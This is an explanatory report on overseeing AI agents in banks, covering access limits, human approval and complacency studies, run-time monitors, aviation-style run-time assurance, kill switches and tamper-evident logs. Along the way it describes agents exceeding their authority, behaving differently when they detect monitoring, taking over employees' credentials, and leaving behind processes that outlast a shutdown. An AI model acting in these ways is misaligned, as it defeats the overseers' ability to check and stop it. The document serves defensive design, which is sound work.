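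Read-only access removes much of the danger. The customer authorises a connection that shows her balances and transactions but can't move money, as she might for a budgeting app. JPMorgan and Citigroup permit this through approved intermediaries. Charles Schwab is developing a connection based on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. The protocol does not itself make a connection read-only, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains, so protection will depend on the permissions Schwab sets. Sacks, who thinks banks should support customers' agents, suggests read-only access for banks that want to limit them. An agent could then warn a customer that she spends too much on restaurants but not pay a bill for her. It would still see her financial history, which its developer would have to protect.

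Delegated access could let the agent do more without the password. A customer might authorise the agent to pay one electricity company up to $200 a month until December, and the bank could enforce the payee, the amount and the date in software. SAFR's rulebook already allows for such mandates from users. Banks would still need to settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake.

### The cost in usefulness

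Limits that stop harmful actions also stop some useful ones. Suppose a software fault charges 400 customers a $35 fee by mistake. Refunding them all would take $14,000, but the agent's $5,000 cap stops it after 142 refunds. The other 258 customers have to wait for staff on the day the agent would be most useful. A manager could raise the cap for that day and set the increase to expire automatically.

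de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring false stops, delay and lost business alongside any reduction in violations. SAFR's log would help with part of this, since it records the time each stage takes. Without such figures, a bank may loosen a limit after a few complaints or keep one that achieves little. It may also deploy fewer agents. One source told the Hindustan Times that the July incident had a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the latest models.

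The Five Eyes agencies put containment ahead of efficiency and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that advice rules out both the fee-refund agent, which handles private data and pays out money, and much of what US banks already do with agents in payments. Account data would remain sensitive even if tight caps made small refunds low-risk. The agencies also recommend considering simpler solutions. For example, a conventional program could reverse duplicated fees, leaving the agent only the requests that require judgement.

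### Powers that only a group of agents holds

Agents that each stay within their limits can together do something the bank never authorised. Suppose a complaints agent can mark a fee as wrongly charged but cannot pay refunds, and a refund agent pays back any fee with that mark. A customer who persuades the complaints agent to mark a valid fee gets the money back, although neither agent has exceeded its permissions. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it.

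One remedy is to let authority shrink but never grow as it passes from agent to agent. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, an internet draft that is not yet a standard, proposes enforcing this with signed policies and a check outside the agent. The World Economic Forum's playbook has a comparable rule for agents that call other agents. In the complaints example, however, no authority passes between the agents. The refund agent uses its own authority and relies on a false record, so the bank has to check the record against its ledger before paying.

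Ten agents that each have a $5,000 daily cap can together pay out $50,000 a day, so agents that draw on the same money also need a shared cap.

Other collective harms involve no forbidden action. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues analyse lending agents that lower an applicant's score when they are less certain of it. Suppose two equally creditworthy applicants each score 700, but the agents deduct 10 points for uncertainty from the first and 40 from the second, who has a short credit history. With a pass mark of 680, only the first gets a loan. Each agent passes its own check because it treats equal adjusted scores equally, yet the bank turns away more people with short histories. A single agent could produce the same result, so the example mainly shows that a check on individual decisions can miss a pattern across them.

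The Five Eyes agencies recommend separating agents that read from agents that act, and requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. An attacker would then have to deceive more than one agent. That may not be much harder if the agents run on the same model, since the same deception could work on all of them. For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend a person's approval as well.

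## Human approval and how it weakens

People can check an AI agent by approving each action before it takes effect, by supervising the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong, or by reviewing its work afterwards. The table shows what a bank's staff would need for each kind of check on the fee-refund agent.

| Form | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The exact refund, the customer's request and the bank's own record of the fee | Enough to read all this while the customer waits | To refuse or change the refund |
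| Supervision with a right to intervene | A live view of the agent's actions, with alarms | Enough to notice a fault and act before the money leaves | To stop the agent without asking a manager |
| Review afterwards | A complete log, including cases nobody questioned | Soon enough to recover the money | To reverse refunds and restrict the agent |

A bank can combine them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also recommends showing a person the agent's whole plan before any consequential step.

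When a person supervises an agent, not objecting counts as approval. In the experiment in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched recordings of an agent using websites. Letting the recording play counted as approval, so a participant who had stopped paying attention would have approved everything.

### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this kind of supervision is difficult. In process plants and aircraft, designers automate the tasks they can and leave a person to do the rest and watch the machine. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the machine, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail.

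Taking over is also hard. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. They also need to know what the plant is doing, and according to Bainbridge, operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

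Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task". A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. This applies less to small refunds, since a clerk can work out whether a fee was due, though not for hundreds of refunds an hour.

### Experiments on complacency

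Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, describes three experiments on it from 2008. In one, by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants supervised a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which participants could check against the system's readings before accepting it. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

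Across the three experiments, between 20 and 75 per cent of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Those who accepted it had generally checked less than the others, but up to half of them had opened every reading they needed to spot the error. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that participants who had seen the aid fail during training were less complacent later.

Reichenbach and colleagues then tested 88 engineering students, warning them all that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail accepted a wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Five of these 11 had looked at all the relevant readings, but four of the five apparently had not taken them in. A log showing that a bank employee opened the customer's account is therefore weak evidence that she checked the refund.

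According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent too, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Seeing an automated system fail can also make people warier of only the function that failed. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, participants who had experienced missed alarms relied less on the alarms afterwards but trusted the diagnoses as much as before. A bank that trains staff with examples of refunds for the wrong amount therefore can't assume they will notice a refund to the wrong person.

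### People approving language-model agents

The largest recent test comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, a programming agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. "Auto mode", in which a model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

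Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose, so programmers might be more careful with their own files. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in Claude Code. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 98 per cent of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of them.

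Approval also depends on the information in the request. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong. The study tested four designs with 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

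| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best design, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they may do worse in service, where unsafe requests are rarer and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

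Most products give reviewers little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the typical approval request shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, with some reports in both groups.

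### Measuring whether approval works

Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long reviewers take, how often they edit the agent's proposals and how often they reject them. These figures can reveal a reviewer who approves everything in two seconds. But a slow reviewer may have been away from her desk, and a low rejection rate may mean that the agent rarely errs. A more direct test is to insert wrong proposals at intervals and count how many the reviewers catch. Software intercepts the inserted proposals, so approving one does no harm.

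Suppose the bank's staff approve refunds above $50, and over a month the bank inserts 40 wrong proposals to test them. Staff catch 28, or 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 55 to 82 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 genuine proposals are wrong, about six will get through at that rate. The ends of the interval give a range of about four to nine.

The bank should also measure wrongful refusals. With the best design, Hossain and colleagues' participants rejected about 14 per cent of correct proposals. At that rate, the bank's staff would refuse or delay about 140 of the 980 correct refunds.

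The test can change the behaviour it measures. With 40 inserted errors and 20 real ones, staff would see three times as many errors as usual and might become more alert. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, but Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that seeing an occasional failure makes people check better. The measured 70 per cent may therefore overstate the share of errors staff would catch if the tests stopped. Inserting 400 errors in the same month would narrow the interval to about 65 to 74 per cent, but it would make the work even less realistic.

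### When approval becomes a formality

If a reviewer approves everything an agent proposes, her review only delays its actions. The agent therefore counts as T3, the tier for agents that ask for help only when unsure, even if it is configured as T2.

The result may be more dangerous than an agent designed for T3. The bank may never have tested whether the agent asks for help when unsure, because a person was supposed to see every action. It may also have set high caps because it assumed staff would catch mistakes. To keep approval meaningful, Hsu and colleagues suggest forcing reviewers to engage when specified hazards arise. For example, the bank could require a reviewer to enter the amount and recipient of an unusual refund from the bank's own records before she can approve the refund.

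### Customer-service handovers and the Army's daily checks

According to Hsu and colleagues, the main risk at T3 is the handoff to a person. Suppose the refund agent hands over a $60 refund after a long conversation. The employee hasn't seen the conversation, so she is like Bainbridge's operator who must take over suddenly. She needs the customer's request, the bank's record of the fee, the relevant policy, any payment the agent has already attempted and the reason for the handover. A summary written by the agent isn't enough, because the agent may have misunderstood the problem. She also needs the authority to pay the refund, or the customer will have to explain everything again to someone else.

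The agent handles the easy cases and passes the hard ones to staff, so they get less practice just as their work becomes more difficult. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift. A bank could similarly send some ordinary fee questions to staff.

At the bank, the agent or a fixed rule decides when to involve a person, whereas at Army Cyber Command people decide which tasks to release to the agents. The agents first work in an isolated test environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports that they must pass a job qualification before the command assigns them missions, and that none may accept operational risk on its own. Human teams check the agents' work every day and retrain agents that make errors. A governance board then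 decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026).

Lieutenant General Eubank, the command's head, said that all work still had a human in the loop, but a daily check happens after the agents have acted, so it can't prevent damage done earlier that day. He also claimed that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a day's output would equal about three months of one person's work, so the daily check could cover only a sample or the main conclusions. DefenseScoop reports that the command already has 17 "agentic mission elements" working on the network every day.

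Eubank also said that none of the agents had yet strayed. The confidence this justifies depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they examined 300 tasks, found no errors and would have caught every one, the command could be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. If they catch only 70 per cent of errors, that bound rises to about 1.4 per cent. The governance board therefore needs to know the reviewers' catch rate before it relies on an agent's clean record.

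### Would fewer approvals protect more?

A common answer to approval fatigue is to ask people less often and choose the requests better. Let *w* be the number of wrong proposals, *s* the share of them that a screening system sends to a reviewer, and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches. If the rest go ahead without review, the number of wrong proposals that take effect is

w × (1 − s × c)

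If staff review all 20 wrong proposals and catch 70 per cent, six get through. Screening misses some errors, which staff then never see. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authority. In these cases it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. If screening found 83 per cent of the bank's wrong refunds, staff would have to catch more than 84 per cent of those for the bank to stop more errors than when staff reviewed everything.

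Screening can help much more if reviewers are very tired. In Anthropic's test, the reviewers' catch rate was 17 per cent early on and 5 per cent late. If screening found 83 per cent of dangerous commands and raised the catch rate from 5 to 17 per cent, reviewers would stop about 14 per cent of all dangerous commands instead of 5 per cent.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying $12 travel insurance. One group had to approve each action. In the second group, a model screened the actions first. People in the third group set their own standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

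| Method | Average number of requests | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Screening by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The model sent all seven excess actions to the participants for approval, and they still approved 46 per cent of them. Receiving fewer requests had not made people more careful. Participants who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions sent to them.

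The study took only about 11 minutes on average, too short to show the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 requests. Participants may also have welcomed some of the excess actions. For instance, 31 people in the rules group received a request to call the airport and confirm a flight, and all of them approved it. Yan added people to that group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

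Asking for approval less often probably helps when people would otherwise face dozens of requests in a session, but what they are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them and only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. People may consider plans more carefully, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Fixed rules can settle some decisions without asking a person for approval. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 31 excess actions. The bank's software could likewise block every payment to a stranger and ask staff only about refunds that require judgement. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

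## Monitoring, stopping and recovery

The fee-refund agent pays most refunds before anyone looks at them, so software has to monitor it while it runs. A run-time monitor checks an agent's actions or state against stated rules during operation. The $50 cap in the payment system applies to each payment separately, but a monitor can check a whole conversation and detect a sequence of steps that is wrong even though the bank permits each one.

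### The monitoring loop

A monitor repeats the same steps for every event, such as a customer's message, a tool call or a reply from the payment system. It observes the event, adds it to the record and checks each rule. It then allows the action, pauses it, reverses it or escalates it to a person. It records each event before checking the rules so that the record also includes the attempts it blocks.

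One rule for the agent might be that refunds of a fee, including any still awaiting confirmation, must never add up to more than the fee. Let *c* be the fee, and let *r*₁ to *r*ₙ be all the refunds of it that the agent or staff have requested, leaving out any that failed. The rule is

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ c

When a customer asks for a $35 fee back and the agent requests the refund, the monitor allows it because refunds of that fee would total $35. If the payment system is slow to reply and the agent asks again, the total would be $70, so the monitor pauses the second request and releases it only if the first one failed. If an employee also refunds the fee through an older system that the monitor can read but not block, the ledger shows $70 paid, and the monitor can reverse one payment. If the reversal would overdraw the customer's account, the monitor escalates the case to staff instead.

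A bank can use the same rules to test an agent and to monitor it in service. For example, a monitor could check the compliance conditions in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* as the agent takes each step.

### Exact checks and judgements

Checking the refund rule takes only addition and access to the bank's ledger. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of evidence "hard" because a fixed procedure can accept or reject it without trusting anything the model wrote. The ledger entry for a refund is hard evidence, while the agent's message "I have refunded your fee" is soft evidence.

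They want the harness to treat a task as complete only when it has hard evidence. For example, the bank could wait to tell the customer about her refund until the ledger shows the payment. They examined 12 public agent systems and harnesses, and only two documented such a requirement, although others may have unpublished ones.

Many of the bank's rules have no exact test.

| Rule | How the monitor checks it | Type of check |
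|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the fee | Adds up ledger entries | Exact |
| Money goes only to the signed-in customer | Compares two account numbers | Exact |
| The agent hands over questions outside its domain | A second model reads the conversation | Judgement |
| The agent explains the fee correctly | A second model compares the answer with the fee policy | Judgement |

A second model that monitors the agent can misread a conversation or be fooled by the same trick. Exact checks can instead fail because a rule is wrong. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers for links to money laundering. During a trial in shadow mode, the agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Software applies even a faulty rule consistently,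 so the bank has to test the monitor's rules as well as the agent.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million actions, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
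| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The chance that a flagged action is harmful is 90/(90 + 9,999), or about 0.9 per cent. Staff would review 112 alarms for each harmful action they found, and at two minutes per alarm, the full set would take 336 hours. If each review cost $1, the bank would pay $112 to find one harmful action, which is reasonable for payments of thousands of dollars but wasteful for refunds of at most $50.

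The bank could change the monitor in several ways.

| Change | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catch 99% of harmful actions | 99 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless actions | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Check only refunds, if they make up 30,000 of the actions and include all the harmful ones | 90 | 299 | 23% |
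| Have a second, independent monitor with the same error rates recheck each alarm | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Catching more of the harmful actions barely changes the share of alarms that are real, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Checking only the actions that can do damage raises that share much more without missing any more harmful actions, provided the bank has correctly identified which actions those are. The second monitor gives the highest share of real alarms but misses nine more harmful actions. Its mistakes also have to be independent of the first monitor's, and two models that read the same angry but honest message may both flag it as attempted fraud.

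Harmful actions that the monitor misses are harder to find than false alarms. Of the almost 990,000 actions that the monitor did not flag, only ten were harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a harmful one. To measure how much the monitor misses, the bank has to plant harmful requests in a test copy of the system, much as it can plant wrong proposals to test its human reviewers.

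### How aviation controls software it cannot verify

Aircraft designers face a similar problem because they cannot use the usual methods to certify autopilots that rely on machine learning. One answer is run-time assurance, in which a simpler and better-tested system takes over when the complex one misbehaves. The standards body ASTM International describes the method in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

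In normal flight, the complex controller (the "complex function" in the standard) flies the aircraft. A safety monitor continuously checks the controller's commands, the aircraft's behaviour or both. If either crosses a set threshold, the monitor triggers a switch that disconnects the controller and connects a recovery function, which might level the wings and climb. The monitor can return control to the complex controller once its behaviour is acceptable again.

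The monitor has to be independent of the controller, simpler and less likely to fail, as Ancel et al. (2022) explain in a study of small unmanned aircraft. Otherwise engineers would only move the problem from one system they cannot verify to another. The refund rule meets this condition because it is one sum and one comparison, whereas a language model that checks another language model does not. The recovery function should also be simple, according to the standard's 2017 wording, which is reproduced in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions.

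The threshold has to leave enough time for recovery. If a drone must stay above 100 metres, falls at 10 metres a second and needs three seconds to recover, the monitor has to act at 130 metres or higher. ASTM requires designers to count every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It also advises them to specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent rapid switching between controllers.

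The standard defines the conditions that the arrangement covers as

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M is the set of conditions in which the monitor can detect misbehaviour, and D_RF is the set in which a recovery function can restore safety. The aircraft is protected only in conditions that belong to both sets. At the bank, a monitor might detect that the agent has just told one customer another's balance, but no recovery function can undo the disclosure, so the bank has to check such messages before the agent sends them.

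ASTM also warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. The 2017 edition treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the controller was performing poorly. Similarly, if a monitor blocks 20 duplicate refunds a day, the bank should find out why the agent keeps requesting them.

### The US Air Force's ground-collision system

The standard's worked example is a ground-collision avoidance system, and the US Air Force has used one on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The system prevents controlled flight into terrain, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues define as a working aircraft hitting the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it in time. Pilots may become disoriented or pass out in a tight turn. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and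 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In the standard's terms, the pilot is the complex function, because a licence does not rule out every human failure. Auto GCAS is a rare example of a run-time monitor with a public record of saving lives, although it is neither a language-model agent nor a weapon.

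In tests that ended in 2010, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, and by 2016 the Air Force had installed it on more than 600 F-16s. If the fly-ups were independent trials, the result would put the failure rate below about 0.2 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. However, fly-ups on the same flight share an aircraft and a pilot, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

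Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, figures that the head of its Israeli arm gives as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory developed or sell the system, but each save involves a particular aircraft and pilot, so the count is easier to check than an estimate of crashes prevented. In one case, a student pilot passed out during training, and the system began the recovery before he regained consciousness.

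Avoiding the ground is nevertheless the lowest of the system's three main priorities, according to the FAA VAIL project. If the system cannot be sure that the danger is real or that it is helping, it does nothing, because frequent unnecessary fly-ups could distract or disorient pilots. The designers could accept this restriction because the system can wait until the last moment. The laws of motion show fairly precisely when a crash has become almost unavoidable, whereas a bank has no similar way to calculate whether a customer is lying.

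Pilots insisted on having the final say, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. The team changed its view after extensive testing, according to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Mark Skoog, a team member, said that even a slight push in the wrong direction could take the aircraft through its minimum altitude. However, Lockheed Martin reports that the system in service has a pilot override. A bank also has to decide who may overrule its monitor. Employees might need to release a single paused refund, but an employee with a long queue should not be able to switch the monitor off.

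### What counts as a safe state for a payment

A safe state is a tested condition that a system enters when it can no longer operate within its limits. An aircraft that is level and climbing away from the ground is safe for the next few minutes. An agent that handles payments or conversations has no single safe state, because the right fallback depends on when the agent stops.

| Moment at which the agent stops | Result of simply switching it off | Safer fallback |
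|---|---|---|
| Before it sends a refund | The customer waits for an answer that never comes | Tell her that staff will reply, and give them the record |
| After it sends a refund but before confirmation | Nobody knows whether she has the money | Block other refunds of that fee until the ledger shows the result |
| Between selling one investment and buying another | The client holds cash while prices move | Pass the unfinished order to a trader immediately |
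| While a customer is reporting a stolen card | A thief can keep spending | Connect her to the fraud line |

The bank has to test each fallback, including whether it will be available. ASTM's standard requires a recovery function to be ready when the monitor selects it. For example, the agent can't rely on handing over to a trader at 3 a.m. if no trader is on duty. If several fallbacks are available, the standard calls for ranking them, for example by how risky their outcomes are.

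### Drift and scattered records

A monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss drift, which is a gradual shift in a system's inputs or performance away from what its testers measured. Suppose a bank's agent usually grants 60 per cent of 5,000 refund requests a month, and one month it grants 63 per cent. Chance alone typically moves the figure by about 0.7 percentage points, so something has probably changed. The agent may be granting refunds it should refuse, or the bank may have introduced a confusing fee that customers are right to dispute. Staff have to review a sample of the decisions to find out which.

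This is one of many difficulties described in NIST's report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026). The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It covers what practitioners find difficult but does not measure how often each problem occurs.

Participants complained that they lacked reliable correct answers to compare with a system's output. Such answers are often late, expensive to produce or never available. For instance, a bank may not learn for weeks, if ever, that a refund was wrong. Surveys are a poor substitute because people tend to ignore them unless they are unhappy. Participants also wanted agreed baselines, with a stated amount of deviation that would trigger a review. The bank might decide in advance, for example, that a deviation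 of more than two points from the baseline requires a review.

Records are often scattered across several systems. A bank's chat platform may log the customer's message, the vendor may log the model's output, and the payment system may log the refund, each with its own reference number and clock. To reconstruct one refund, an investigator has to match all three. A shared reference number that follows the request from system to system would make this much easier. Reconstructing events is harder with many agents, because messages take time to travel and no one can capture every agent's state at the same instant. The logs also contain private data, so a bank cannot simply hand them all to an outside monitoring company.

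Some AI models may behave differently when they can tell that someone is monitoring or testing them. If the agent does this, finding no problems in conversations it could recognise as monitored would be weak evidence that it behaves well in the others. The bank can reduce this problem by monitoring every conversation in the same way and giving the agent no sign of which ones staff will read.

One participant pointed out that it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly. A dashboard protects people only if someone has the authority and instructions to act on it. For each alarm, the bank has to specify who must respond, by when, and what they are allowed to do. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist and former OCC official, told the Hindustan Times that agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal and that banks are putting much more emphasis on monitoring them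 in service.

### Scheduled checks for agents that nobody watches

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes an agent that lawyers at a large aerospace company built for themselves. The agent had begun to handle sensitive work when someone asked how the department would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would receive the warning, and nobody knew.

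An agent in service can deteriorate even if its operator changes nothing. The vendor may update the model, a permission may expire, or a document the agent consults may go out of date. Some of these changes produce an error message, but others leave the agent answering confidently from old or incomplete information. The person responsible for the agent may also have left the company.

The proposal's scheduled checks test whether the agent meets a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions. An agent that extracts data from technical documents, for example, must be able to reach its sources, return current material for sample questions, have working tools, include the required fields in its output, and have a valid owner. A failed condition is a reason not to rely on the agent until someone has investigated, even though its next answer may still be correct.

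How often to check an agent's work should depend on how long a mistake can still be corrected. If a bank can usually recover a wrong payment within three days, a weekly check could find the fault too late to recover the money. A daily check would leave at least two days to act, though it would cost more and produce more alarms.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. The researchers built a prototype auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios they had written themselves. It reached the expected conclusion in all six, including two where the right answer was that the available evidence could not settle the question. The test did not measure how many real faults the auditor would find or how many false alarms it would raise. The auditor also depends on a model that can change, so someone has to monitor it too. Rerunning a fixed set of cases with known answers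 after every update would be a reasonable start.

### Kill switches and leftover processes

A kill switch cuts an agent off from the systems it acts on. After the Hugging Face incident, several US banks began reviewing their kill switches, according to four sources cited by the Hindustan Times. The banks want to be able to disconnect a faulty or compromised agent and find any processes it created. They are also studying how to detect an agent that has started using an employee's credentials, because cancelling the agent's own credentials would not stop it.

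Switching off the model alone can leave a lot running. Refund requests may be waiting in a queue, and the payment system will process them whether or not the model is still on. The agent may have scheduled a task for tomorrow, started another agent or saved a copy of a credential. To stop the fee-refund agent properly, the bank would have to do the following:

1. Cancel its credentials, along with any credentials derived from them.
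2. Block its tool calls and hold the requests that are already in the queue.
3. Find and stop the scheduled tasks, programs and other agents that it started.
4. Check the ledger for payments that have left but have no confirmation.
5. Preserve the records and pass open conversations to staff.

The bank can carry out the third step only if it has prepared for it. If the harness labels every process with the identity of the agent that created it, staff can search for the label. Otherwise they have to work out which of thousands of programs belong to the agent. The agent must not be able to remove the labels or reach the switch. The bank should also test and time the whole procedure, because the longer it takes to stop an agent, the more the agent can pay out.

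### Records that reveal tampering

Investigators need records of which systems the agent used, what it did there and whether a person approved its actions. Banks have been separating these records more firmly from their agents.

A hash chain makes alterations easier to detect. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. In the scheme of Ng and colleagues, each entry in the log has a fingerprint computed from its own contents and from the fingerprint of the previous entry:

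hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the event and *H* is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes a $60 refund to $40 in entry 500, the fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who could rewrite the entire log could recompute all the fingerprints, so the bank should regularly store the latest one in a separate system. The chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every event, so the bank still has to compare the log with the ledger.

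### Reversing what the agent did

The bank can use a good record to work out what to reverse, but each reversal is a new action with its own risks. If the bank takes back a mistaken $35 refund after the customer has spent the money, it may overdraw her account and trigger another fee, so staff may prefer to let her keep the refund. When an agent has made hundreds of changes, the order in which staff reverse them matters too. If the agent paid a mistaken refund and then closed the account, staff have to reopen the account before they can take the refund back.

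Ng and colleagues suggest that a harness could require proof that a database change can be reversed within ten minutes, which it would get by trying the reversal on a saved copy. This works for records inside the bank, but not for an email that a customer has read or money that has reached another bank, so the agent's monitor has to catch those actions before they happen.

### When stopping an agent does harm

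The more work an agent does, the more disruption it causes when it stops. One source told the Hindustan Times that banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. An applicant whose loan is delayed could lose the house she wants to buy. If reviews of suspicious payments stop, the bank has to either delay honest customers' payments or let possibly criminal ones through.

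A bank that shuts down a fraud-detection agent has very little time to replace it, because payments keep arriving. Suppose the agent screens 10,000 card payments an hour, of which ten are fraudulent and worth an average of $400. If the bank approves everything while the agent is off, it loses up to $4,000 an hour. If it declines everything, it turns away 9,990 honest purchases an hour, some by people trying to buy fuel or medicine. A backup with a few fixed rules, such as declining large purchases in countries the customer has never visited, would perform worse than the agent but much better than approving or declining everything.

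The bank can weigh the harms with a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent, and *S* the harm that stopping would cause. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > S

With the monitor described above, *p* is about 0.9 per cent, so *H* must be at least 112 times *S*. Pausing one large payment for two minutes may pass this test, but shutting down fraud detection for the whole bank on a single alarm almost certainly would not. If an exact check shows that the agent has tried to pay a stranger, *p* is close to 1 and a much stronger response makes sense. The bank can therefore match the response to the evidence by pausing one action, closing one conversation, withdrawing one tool or disconnecting the agent.

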